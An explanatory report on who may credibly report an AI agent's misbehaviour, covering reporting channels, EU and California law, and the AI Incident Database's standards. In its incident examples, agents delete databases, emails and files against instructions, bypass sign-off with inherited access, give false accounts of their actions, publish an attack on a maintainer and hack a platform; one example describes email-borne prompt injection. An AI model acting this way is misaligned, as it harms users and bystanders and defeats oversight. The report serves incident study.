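# Who may credibly report an AI agent's misbehavior, and how reports are weighed

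## Agents, incidents and what a report claims

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or other authority a person has given it. For example, a coding agent edits files and runs commands on a programmer's machine, and a browser agent fills in forms and pays with a stored card. In *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) similarly describes an agent as a system that perceives its environment, acts on it with some autonomy, and uses tools as needed to reach specific goals.

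The developer is the organization that built the AI system. The deployer runs the agent in the setting where something went wrong, and may be a bank, a hospital or an individual. Sometimes the developer is also the deployer. European Union law calls the developer the "provider", a term defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

The first person to notice an agent misbehaving may be a customer, a bystander, a security researcher or a competitor, rather than someone at the organization that developed or deployed it. An account from such a person, or from a user acting independently of the developer and deployer, is a third-party report. Whoever receives one has to decide how much of it to believe, usually without having seen the event.

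### Why an agent is harder to report than a chatbot

A chatbot's bad answer is easy to report because the user can copy it, and the answer itself is most of the evidence. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a security report about an agent would need to contain. They point out that an event with an ordinary AI system may involve one input and one output, whereas an agent's involves a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory lookups, and the mistake could be in any of them.

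*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies 695 documented failures and opens with three that show what changes as a system does more by itself. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it loved him and continued for two hours despite his repeated requests to go back to searching the web, though he could have closed the window. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's live database, against explicit instructions to change nothing, and he found out afterwards. Later that year, Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours, affecting people who had never dealt with the agent.

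Much of an agent's work happens out of its user's sight. One person in Wang and colleagues' collection asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop and could not see which files it was removing. A folder with some 15 years of family photographs disappeared. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. In cases where the agent's reaction to the damage was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened 68% of the time and gave a false account of what it had done another 11% of the time. In cases where it was known whether the user noticed the damage, 83% noticed at once, about one in ten noticed later, and 8% never did. Security researchers found the cases in that last group. Users don't report damage they haven't noticed, so the true share of unnoticed damage is presumably higher.

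An agent can also act with a person's permissions. Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it skip the two-person sign-off that Amazon normally requires for such a change. To an outsider, what an agent does with someone's access looks like that person's own action. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want reports to record whether the agent was using a particular user's access or its own identity.

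An agent can harm people who have no part in running or using it. These people know what happened to them but almost nothing about the agent. One agent, while testing what a booking system would let it do, removed another member from a waitlist and then could not put that person back. After Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the Matplotlib charting library, rejected another agent's code, the agent published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping.

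The developer or deployer keeps most of the traces an agent leaves. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) write in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that an investigator would want the logs (records the system made while the agent ran), documentation of the system, and details of the tools it used. A user has a little of this information, such as which accounts and permissions the agent had and what software was on the machine, but a bystander typically has none.

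### Incident, flaw and vulnerability

An incident is a specific event in which an AI system contributed to harm or near harm. A flaw is a condition or behavior that allows a violation of a safety, security or other policy, whether or not harm has followed. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

The same behavior, such as deleting things without waiting for the user's approval, can be any of these. In an incident in early 2026, a safety director at Meta watched an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program, delete more than 200 of her emails while she told it to stop. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that she attributed this to the agent losing her instruction to wait when it summarized its own conversation history. If she was right, the tendency to lose instructions this way is a flaw, and it affects anyone whose agent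 summarizes its history similarly, even if they have lost no email. Zhong and colleagues counted 28 reports in which an instruction had been lost this way.

The deletion becomes a vulnerability if an outsider can trigger it on purpose, for example by hiding an instruction in an email that the agent will read. In 2025, researchers showed that such an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data to an attacker. Microsoft fixed the problem, known as EchoLeak, after the researchers reported it.

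Papers define "flaw", "incident" and "hazard" differently. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" as the broadest term, covering problems whether or not they involve malice or have caused harm so far. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as any event that caused or could have caused harm, including near misses. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the OECD's definitions, which reserve "incident" for events that led to harm and use "hazard" for those that plausibly could. Sources also classify EchoLeak differently. Ezell and colleagues discuss it under the heading of an incident, while *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) codes it as a demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer. The registry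 codes the Replit deletion as realized harm.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports, of which 158 were incidents with confirmed harm, 49 showed a working attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated impact. Calling all 290 "incidents" would be wrong for nearly half of them.

### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose Ruth asks an agent to tidy her team's shared drive over a weekend. On Monday her colleague Daniel cannot find the Suppliers folder. He writes to the developer that its agent deleted the folder without permission and that the team has lost two years of contracts.

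Daniel has made four claims: somebody or something deleted the folder, this agent did it, nobody authorized it, and harm followed. Each can be true while the next is false, though he probably thinks of them as one claim.

Even the first could be wrong. Ruth may have moved the folder, or an administrator may have changed Daniel's access, so that the contracts are still in place but he can't see them.

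Even if the folder is gone, a faulty synchronization program on someone's laptop, another colleague or a different agent could have removed it. The drive's history may not help, because if the agent worked through Ruth's account, its deletions and hers appear under the same name. Organizations with far more resources than Daniel have the same problem. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced in July that an autonomous agent had broken into the AI hosting platform's systems, and that the company did not know which model was behind it. Five days later, ITPro quoted OpenAI as saying that its own models had done it during an internal test. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI had not noticed its agent's days-long hack, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Hugging Face could establish the break-in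 but relied on OpenAI to identify the models responsible, and for a while neither company had the whole story. Even without time pressure, Kumar and colleagues, working from published sources, marked the agent's causal role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records.

Suppose the agent did delete the folder. Ruth may have told it to clear out anything that nobody had opened for a year, and then approved a list that included Suppliers, without Daniel knowing. Zhong and colleagues excluded reports in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. A developer reading Daniel's message would want to do the same, but couldn't tell from the message alone whether Ruth had requested the deletion.

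Authorization is the hardest of the four to settle afterwards. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* examines what evidence would have settled each of nine reported incidents. For the Meta director's inbox, the software would have needed to record her consent in structured form, separately from the conversation, and the agent would have needed to make the deletions through a structured tool call. Even a recorded approval can leave authorization in doubt. In another of the nine cases, an agent got the location of a user's home directory wrong and ran a command that erased it. A user can approve the exact text of such a command without approving the loss of any particular file.

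It also matters whose permission the agent had. Ruth may have given it permission without having the right to do so on behalf of Daniel, who wrote half the contracts. A denial can be as hard to check as an accusation. The Decoder reported that the anonymous operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh says he neither commissioned the post nor read it before it went up. Outsiders have little beyond his word for that. The post itself was public, so nobody needed a witness to show that it existed. Even so, the AI Incident Database entry that contains *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) has "Allegedly" in its title, qualifying the claim that the agent published the post.

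Finally, suppose that nobody authorized the deletion. The drive may keep deleted folders for thirty days, and Ruth may restore this one quickly. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could determine reversibility, 31% were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort and 40% could not be fully reversed. If Ruth recovers everything, Daniel's claim of harm fails. The deletion would still be an incident under Wei and Heim's definition, as a near miss, but at most a hazard under the OECD's.

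A later claim does not always depend on the earlier ones. If Ruth authorized the deletion and no backup exists, the third claim is false but the fourth is still true, because the contracts are gone either way. But Daniel's sentence is true only if all four claims are. A reader who is 90% confident of each claim, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only about 66% confident that all four are true (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

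A good reporting form separates the claims a report makes. The OECD framework that Perset and colleagues describe has 29 items, including separate ones for a description of the incident, the AI system's relation to it, the type of harm, and the submitter's connection to the event. No item directly covers whether anyone had authorized the act. The closest is an optional item on unintended or wrongful use.

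### Standing, credibility and reliability

Standing is the right to have a channel receive and consider one's report. It has no bearing on whether the report is correct. Daniel, unlike Ruth, is not the developer's customer, so a channel open only to account holders would reject his report however good his evidence was. The OECD form would accept it because he is an "affected stakeholder".

Credibility is how far a particular report deserves belief, given its evidence and its source. It can differ from claim to claim. Daniel is a good witness that the folder is missing, since he looked for it. He is a weaker witness on what removed it, and he can say almost nothing about whether the removal was authorized until he talks to Ruth. If he attaches a page of the drive's history showing 340 deletions in four seconds on Sunday morning, his claim about what removed the folder becomes much more credible,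 because no person clicks that fast. Some doubt remains, since a synchronization program could also delete files at that speed.

Reliability is how often a reporter's past claims have proved true. If Daniel had filed ten earlier reports and nine had proved true, his reliability would be 90%. More likely he has never filed one, so his reliability is unknown rather than low. A good record lends some credibility to a new report but doesn't settle it, because even a careful colleague may misread an empty screen. A reporter with a poor record may still attach a decisive log.

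### Where a report can go

Incident databases are public catalogs of events in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. People review each entry before it goes into the AI Incident Database, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers its entries from news outlets.

CVE-style disclosure is named after Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a voluntary program whose members give each publicly disclosed security vulnerability its own identifier. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), behavior with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, so Daniel would probably have to show how an attacker could cause the deletion.

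App store reviews are the star ratings and short comments that people leave on an app's download page. Prospective customers and the developer read them.

People file abuse reports, usually through a form or a button, to tell a company that an account or content on its service breaks the rules. OpenAI's form for reporting content, one of 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, covers only OpenAI's own systems.

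## Who is entitled to report

Daniel couldn't report the missing folder through a form for account holders, but he could report it to an incident database. A European regulator would also accept his report, but only if he alleged that someone had broken the law. These rules matter because people in different positions see different parts of what an agent does, and nobody outside the company sees all of it.

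### What each kind of reporter sees and wants

Ruth, the agent's user, knows what she asked for, which accounts she connected and what she approved. That makes her the best outside witness to what the agent was authorized to do, while Daniel could say almost nothing about it. She also has the most reason to slant her report, because if she approved the list of folders without reading it, blaming the agent would spare her embarrassment.

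Other users want a refund and tend to complain to whoever sold them the product. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers with a product problem reported it to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% and to a government agency 10%. If an agent's seller built it on another firm's model, that firm may never hear of the problem.

Daniel is a bystander. He can describe the damage and when he noticed it, and he has no mistake of his own to hide. He may want his contracts back, compensation or just an apology, and if money is at stake he has a reason to overstate what was in the folder. Incident databases and public authorities accept reports from people like him. He can't report through a feedback button inside the product because he doesn't use the product.

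An independent researcher sets out to make an agent fail, keeps the inputs and outputs, and can usually repeat the test. This produces good evidence of a flaw, but weaker evidence of how often the failure happens in ordinary use. Researchers gain credit, publications and sometimes payment for valid reports through bug bounty programs. These incentives favor alarming results. Many researchers still report nothing, or tell only one of several affected developers, partly because they lack legal protection for good-faith testing, according to *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025).

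An employee of the developer or deployer may have the logs themselves. The law treats insiders and outsiders so differently that it helps to compare employees' accounts with third-party reports. Employees risk their jobs by reporting. Some also have a grudge or want to give their version before somebody blames them. Wei and Heim find that fear of exposure and reprisal is a main reason individuals in other industries stay silent, and that the fear persists even when reports are anonymous.

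A competitor can buy and test an AI agent, and it hears from customers who have switched. It has the staff to document a failure and gains business if the failure becomes known. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a lawyers' guide, notes that a company could use the EU's complaint procedure against its competitors. A competitor's report may still be accurate, but its motive is a reason to ask what it left out.

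Any of these people may report anonymously. The recipient then can't tell a bystander from a competitor, and often can't ask a follow-up question.

The reporter could also be another AI system. An agent that works alongside other agents may have a record of tool calls that no person watched, but it can also give a muddled account. Shambaugh quotes a comment by the agent that attacked him in a post included in the AI Incident Database's entry on the case. The agent wrote that its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers, but it also seemed to claim that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance. Shambaugh advised readers not to give the comment much weight. The EU's complaint right belongs to "any natural or legal person", so a person or company would have to submit an AI system's report and take responsibility for it.

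### Twelve channels and one form

Longpre and colleagues give the best account of what channels accept. They compared the scope and rules of 12 prominent reporting systems, then examined their forms field by field. Four of the systems belong to developers, with one each at Anthropic and Google and two at OpenAI. The rest include the security coordinators CERT/CC and CISA, the OECD's monitor, and volunteer or nonprofit databases such as the AI Incident Database.

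The four developer forms accept reports only about the developer's own systems, while the other eight accept reports about anyone's. Three of the 12 allow anonymous reports (Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's). Nine allow public disclosure, and the operators of eight coordinate with other organizations. OpenAI's bug bounty form has four required fields, and CISA's has between 18 and 20, depending on the answers. Counting optional fields, the range is 7 to 53.

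A longer form draws fewer reports but gives the recipient enough detail to act on them. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the person reached it and the person's location, yet most forms collect only the model's name. Even the name can be hard to supply for an agent, because Daniel may know which company's logo is on the agent without knowing whose model it runs on.

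The numbers describe what the forms permit, not whether anyone reads an anonymous report as carefully as a signed one. Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025, including 14 academics and nine people from AI developers. They list no category for ordinary users or people harmed by an AI system. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and a bystander is presumably even less likely to know.

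Their remedy is FLARE-AI, a single form that can send one report to many recipients. The reporter first indicates whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form ends the ordinary process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions appear next. Daniel, for example, would answer that harm had occurred, and would see questions about malicious use only if he thought such use plausible. He would have to fill in six fields and could fill in up to 30.

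The software then converts his answers into a standard file format that other organizations' systems can read. It preselects the developers, coordinators and databases that should receive the report, based on the product he named. He can change the selection, send the report, or download it and send it himself. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally.

When Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released the demo in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) on July 1, only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly from it. For everyone else on the list, the demo produced a file and a set of names, and the reporter had to send the report. Longpre and colleagues also leave it to later research to measure whether the form increases reporting or speeds up triage. They have tested whether security researchers could use early versions to report flaws they had already found.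 That test is useful, but its participants already knew what a flaw report looks like.

### Who must report and who may

The laws discussed here require companies to report and permit everyone else to. The EU's AI Act does this in separate articles. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may file an incomplete report first if a complete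 one follows.

The provider must then investigate, and may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has told the authorities. Article 73 gives outsiders no role in this process, but a provider may first learn of an incident from an outsider's message, which could start the 15-day period.

Most agents that tidy shared drives are probably not high-risk systems. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as the European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance on Article 73.

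Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets any person or company with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*. The complainant needn't have suffered harm, and Mondaq's lawyers read the article as requiring no special interest in the matter.

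The Article 85 right to complain covers only infringements of the Act, though, whereas Article 73 covers incidents. If the provider followed the rules, Daniel has no grounds for complaint under the Act, even if he can prove that an agent destroyed his contracts. A competitor who has lost nothing but finds that the provider lacks a required document has a stronger complaint than he does.

A complaint must also go to the right office. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* accepts complaints only about systems that the AI Office alone supervises. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, these are mainly systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle the rest. Complainants using the tool must give their names and contact details.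 PPC Land also notes that the EU has moved deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027, so reports under Article 73 may be scarce until then.

Companies that build on another firm's model have had their own complaints channel since the summer of 2026. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to explain why they qualify and give their names. The company they complain about can see the file, according to PPC Land. A small firm that depends on a large developer's model might reasonably decide not to complain.

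Insiders get more protection because Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which forbids retaliation against people who report breaches they learned of through work. The directive covers employees, contractors and suppliers. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, though some member states may be slow to implement it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Since November 2025, the AI Office has also run a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a provider, including shareholders and board members (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through an inbox that the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes as secure.

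An engineer at the developer can report to the AI Office anonymously, but Daniel can't. The reason is that the engineer could lose a job. That is a weaker reason to deny anonymity to someone in Shambaugh's position, since an agent has already researched him and published an attack.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets developers and members of the public use the same mechanism to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The section that Counsel Stack reproduces requires each report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). A developer can provide all of this, but a member of the public, who can give the date and the statement,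 may struggle with the legal reasons and usually won't know whether the developer was using the model internally.

Most agent misbehavior also falls far below the threshold. CalMatters (2025) describes the public channel as a way to report catastrophic-risk incidents, which would not include a deleted folder. Developers, unlike the public, have a deadline for reporting. An analysis for the California Legislature, written while SB 53 was still a bill, gives the deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat, and adds that the bill protects employees who report certain risks.

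New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

It is hard to tell how much people use these channels, because neither Cal OES's portal page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, nor the Commission's page for downstream providers says how many reports have been received. SB 53 requires Cal OES to send the Legislature and the governor an anonymized summary each year from 2027. That summary may be all that outsiders see, since CalMatters reports that the public can't use records requests to obtain incident reports filed by companies and employees.

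Wei and Heim compare reporting systems along seven dimensions, which make up the rows of the table below.

| | EU Article 73 | EU Article 85 | EU whistleblower tool | SB 53, reports from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Accountability | Accountability | Accountability | Mostly learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Provider, to a national authority | Any person or company, to a national authority or the AI Office | People with a professional link to a provider, to the AI Office | Anyone, to Cal OES |
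| Type of incident | Safety and rights | Any breach of the Act | Any breach of the Act | Safety |
| How far the risk has materialized | Harm | No harm needed | No harm needed | Mostly severe harm |
| Enforcement | Mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Provider gives its name | AI Office requires a name | Anonymous if the reporter wishes | Confidential |
| What follows | Provider investigates and authority acts | Authority takes the complaint into account | AI Office can ask follow-up questions | Summary for lawmakers and the governor |

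Which policy goal each law serves is a matter of judgment. SB 53 counts as "mostly learning" because its reports go to an emergency agency rather than a regulator of AI companies. RAISE would count as enforcement, like Article 73, because both oblige companies to report.

Wei and Heim argue that one reporting system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people won't volunteer their mistakes to someone who can fine them. American aviation avoids this problem by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collect voluntary safety reports. NASA's system has received more than two million reports since 1975. A similar system for railroads attracted only 23 of about 800 companies.

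The conflict is milder for outsiders. Daniel has no reason to fear a fine on the developer, so a channel that leads to penalties won't deter him. Ruth might hesitate because she gave the agent its access.

### A maintainer who was not the user

Shambaugh neither ran the agent that attacked him nor used it. He had closed its proposed change to Matplotlib's code because the project requires a human to take part in new contributions. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, responded by publishing a post about him that ran to roughly 1,100 words. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the event to February 11, 2026, and collects six reports on it, four of which are Shambaugh's own blog posts.

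Shambaugh had a good deal of evidence. Both the dispute over the code and the attack were public, and the programmer Simon Willison had described the account and its reply by the next day (Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*). Using a method that a reader had sent him, Shambaugh then collected the account's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. Nobody works for 59 hours without sleeping, so a program was almost certainly running the account. The record is much weaker evidence that nobody had told the program to attack him, since a single message would have been enough.

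Shambaugh couldn't find out who had deployed the agent, which model it used or what its instructions were. OpenClaw agents keep a description of their personality in a file named SOUL.md, which both the operator and the agent can edit. In another post in the AI Incident Database, he wrote that either someone had told the agent to retaliate, or harmless-looking instructions had led it to retaliate on its own. He asked people running OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs, and offered to let the operator stay anonymous. As proof of ownership, he asked the operator to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

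The operator came forward anonymously after six days. In the last of Shambaugh's posts in the AI Incident Database, the operator calls the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had run on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything it did. The operator's messages to it were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent mentioned a maintainer's comment, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator also released SOUL.md, which contained instructions for the agent not to back down when it was right and to "call things out". After the attack drew criticism, the operator told the agent to act more professionally and left it running.

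This was far more than Shambaugh could have discovered, and he could check little of it. Publishing the account on the agent's blog showed that the operator controlled the blog, but not what the operator had told the agent a week earlier. Shambaugh had no logs beyond the activity on GitHub. The operator also had an obvious interest in seeming uninvolved.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that its operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person, not an agent, wrote the post or had a chatbot write it. A reader could accept his report that an agent attacked him, which he considered 95% likely, and still doubt that the agent misbehaved on its own initiative.

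Few formal channels would have suited him. A developer's form is for that developer's systems, and he didn't know whose model had written the post. FLARE-AI's automatic routing also relies on the reporter to name the system. The AI Office would probably have sent him elsewhere, since OpenClaw was running on other companies' models, and SB 53 is for catastrophes. He could publish on his own blog without anyone's permission, and the AI Incident Database collected his posts from there.

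If the database had accepted reports only from users and companies, its entry would have lost four of its six reports. But including them makes the entry depend heavily on one man with a grievance. Professional journalists weren't necessarily more reliable. One of the other two reports is Ars Technica's retraction of a story on the case that had attributed to Shambaugh quotations made up by an AI tool.

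### Should anyone be allowed to report?

The case for open standing rests on three premises: outsiders often witness an agent's misbehavior, a recipient can judge the evidence in a report without relying on who sent it, and sorting the reports takes a manageable amount of work. If all three are true, recipients have little reason to turn anyone away because of who they are.

Evidence from other industries gives some support to the premise about witnesses. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the American aviation regulator's database and added details to another 7% that others had submitted. In a hospital emergency department, patients and their families identified some incidents that staff had missed. But manufacturers submit an estimated 90% of reports in the main American database for medical products,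 because the law requires them to. A skeptic could conclude that a strict reporting duty on developers would bring in most of the important reports, without the work of handling reports from everyone else.

That works only when the developer knows what happened. A medical device maker hears from hospitals, which have their own duties to report, but an agent's developer may hear from nobody. In Shambaugh's case, no single company could have seen everything that happened.

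Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, makes a more radical objection in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026). He argues that outside researchers used to offer maintainers scarce insight, but maintainers can now get the same insight by running an AI model on their own code, so outsiders who do this for them add little. He is probably right about many software vulnerabilities, which stay in the code for anyone to find. But a developer can't learn from testing that a particular incident happened, such as the disappearance of Daniel's contracts on a particular Sunday.

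Some evidence can be judged apart from its sender. Anyone could read the attack on Shambaugh, whatever they thought of him. This doesn't work when the sender made the evidence or is the only person who has it. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), by the maintainer of the data-transfer tool curl, dissects one invented vulnerability report. The report looked like evidence, but it described a function that didn't exist and included output from a debugging session that had never taken place. SOUL.md has a similar weakness, since Shambaugh allowed that the operator might have made the whole thing up.

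Even genuine evidence may mislead people. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked to the agent's post without his account of the dispute. So in many cases the recipient has reason to ask who the sender is and what they might have left out, but not to refuse the report. Wei and Heim make a similar point about anonymity, which encourages people to come forward but may leave the recipient with a less reliable report and no way to follow it up.

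The premise about the effort of handling reports is the weakest. In February 2026 Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty after what he called "ridiculous levels" of reports, many of them AI-written nonsense. The quality then improved, but sorting the reports became harder for other reasons. By the autumn, AI tools were finding real bugs but were often wrong about whether they mattered for security, several people were sending in the same bug, and each report took between hours and days to assess. GitHub split its own bounty into a public and a private program in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

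Some invented numbers show where the cost comes from. Suppose a channel receives 1,000 reports a month, a first look takes ten minutes, and 5% of the reports deserve a six-hour investigation. The first looks take about 167 hours and the investigations 300, or about three full-time staff in total. Investigating every report would take 6,000 hours, or nearly 38 staff. If the bad reports are so polished that a first look takes an hour, the total rises from 467 hours to 1,300, or about eight staff. A large developer can therefore afford to accept reports from anyone if it can reject most bad ones quickly, but open-source projects run by volunteers can't afford even three staff.

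Defenders of open standing reply that the right to submit a report does not include a right to be believed or to get a full investigation. Article 85 lets anyone complain, and requires only that the authority take the complaint into account. A channel's operators can require a date and a description, merge duplicates, reject a report that cites a nonexistent function, and review reports from people with a good record first. None of this requires barring newcomers, which would exclude most harmed bystanders, since they may only ever file one report.

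This answers the worry about gullibility but only part of the worry about workload, because someone still has to do an initial review of each report. Valsorda's complaint is about the quick acknowledgment, investigation, regular updates and public credit that recipients traditionally owe security researchers. A channel could drop most of these courtesies and still accept reports from anyone.

The argument for open standing is also stronger for incidents than for vulnerabilities. If a project ignores a stranger's bug report, someone else with the same tools will probably find the bug again, but Daniel may be the only person who can tell the developer about the folder.

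## What an AI incident database vouches for

Suppose the developer never answers Daniel, so he publishes his account of the missing folder, and an editor at the AI Incident Database creates an entry from it. The entry's number, date and neutral summary make it look more settled than an unanswered message, but nobody has looked at the drive. Daniel's claim is now an allegation on record, which is a published claim that someone has sourced, dated and filed without establishing whether it is true. A finding is a conclusion that someone, such as a court or an engineer with the logs, reaches after checking.

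Atherton and McGregor (2026) write in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that the database "records publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm" and does not adjudicate every factual claim. They warn researchers not to read an entry's title as a finding of legal liability or technical causation. The editors vouch only that a public source describes a specific event in which an AI system played a part, and that the entry represents the source fairly.

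In the database editors' guide, a "report" is any source document attached to an entry, whether a court filing or a social media post, and an "incident ID" is their short account of the event. A second news story, a lawsuit or an apology about the same event goes under the existing ID, so one incident may have ten reports.

### Five questions about Daniel's folder

Before creating an entry, an editor asks whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system is identifiable, whether there was harm or credible near harm, whether the system helped cause it, and whether the evidence is adequate.

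Daniel's account meets the requirement for a specific event, since a named folder vanished on a particular Sunday. The editor can list the model as unknown, but the source must establish that some AI system was involved. If Daniel blames the agent only because it was running that weekend, the entry should probably wait.

To judge causation, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The system needn't be the only cause or even the main one. If a faulty synchronization program emptied the folder while the agent was tidying elsewhere, the agent is not implicated. But if Ruth approved the agent's list of deletions, the agent is implicated, because she would not otherwise have thought of deleting Suppliers. An entry can therefore meet the database's standard even if the agent did what its user had authorized. The five questions cover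 three of the four claims in Daniel's message, namely the deletion, the agent's part in it and the harm, but not the claim about authorization.

Harm has to go beyond ordinary inconvenience, and losing two years of contracts clearly does. If Ruth restored everything, the editor would have to decide whether the case was a near harm, which requires that something independent of the AI system prevented the damage. In Atherton and McGregor's example, a robot that a worker unplugs in time is a near harm, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually isn't. An editor could argue for including Ruth's case because the drive, not the agent, kept the deleted files. Another editor might call a morning without the folder an ordinary inconvenience.

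The standard for evidence is lenient. One source must support the essential event, and the editor must be able to state any uncertainty without making the entry speculative.

By these criteria, thousands of complaints alone do not make a service outage an incident. A security demonstration that harmed nobody, such as EchoLeak, is normally an "issue", the database's term for a hazard that has not yet led to an event. A study that reports a pattern without identifying individual cases is also an issue.

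### Sources and hedges

Each new entry has one main source, which editors choose in a set order of preference. They look first for a primary public document, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing or a company's own disclosure, then for an independent report with clear sourcing, and then for a specialist or local source with facts that appear nowhere else. A firsthand social media post comes last, and editors may use one when it is the only direct evidence and they can either preserve or corroborate it. Because a saved copy is enough, an editor could base an entry on Daniel's post without anyone confirming what he wrote.

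This order ranks a company's account of its own agent above that of the person the agent harmed. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that an institution's documents can be authoritative about what it did but self-protective about who was responsible. They recommend combining such documents with journalism. If the developer announced that the deletions came through Ruth's account, the announcement would be decent evidence of what the developer's records showed but weak evidence that Ruth wanted the folder deleted.

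Editors are supposed to show this kind of uncertainty in an entry's title. They use "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" for a claim that rests on a source's word or a pending lawsuit. When a company admits an event, editors state the event directly but stay cautious about disputed causes. When a court or regulator formally finds a violation, editors state the finding and, where useful, name the court or regulator. If the parties settle without an admission, the wrongdoing remains "alleged".

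Atherton and McGregor don't rank the three hedging words, so "reportedly" doesn't necessarily mark a claim as more likely than "allegedly" does. Each word also covers a wide range of evidence. One entry listed on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page says a former California police officer "Reportedly" used a license-plate reader system to track a woman and her partners. According to the headline of the attached source, he pleaded guilty to illegally searching police databases to track people. The headline doesn't name the license-plate system, which may be why the editor kept the hedge. An entry based only on Daniel's post could also use "reportedly".

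Under a separate test in the guide, editors should apply the tag "AI agent systems" only when the evidence shows that a system took consequential action over several steps, through tools, permissions or delegated authority. Access to tools is not enough, and neither is a company's use of the word "agentic". Editors should then describe the authority the system used, such as permission to delete files or send messages.

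This test guards against marketing, but it also favors reporters who could watch the agent work. Ruth could show the agent listing folders, choosing some and deleting them. Daniel has only a missing folder and perhaps a page of timestamps, so an editor might reasonably leave the tag off his case, even though it did involve an agent.

If later reporting undermines an entry's central claim, the editors should revise the entry or remove it from the incident collection. Anyone who relies on an entry therefore needs to check its current version and read the attached sources.

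### How other collections admit a record

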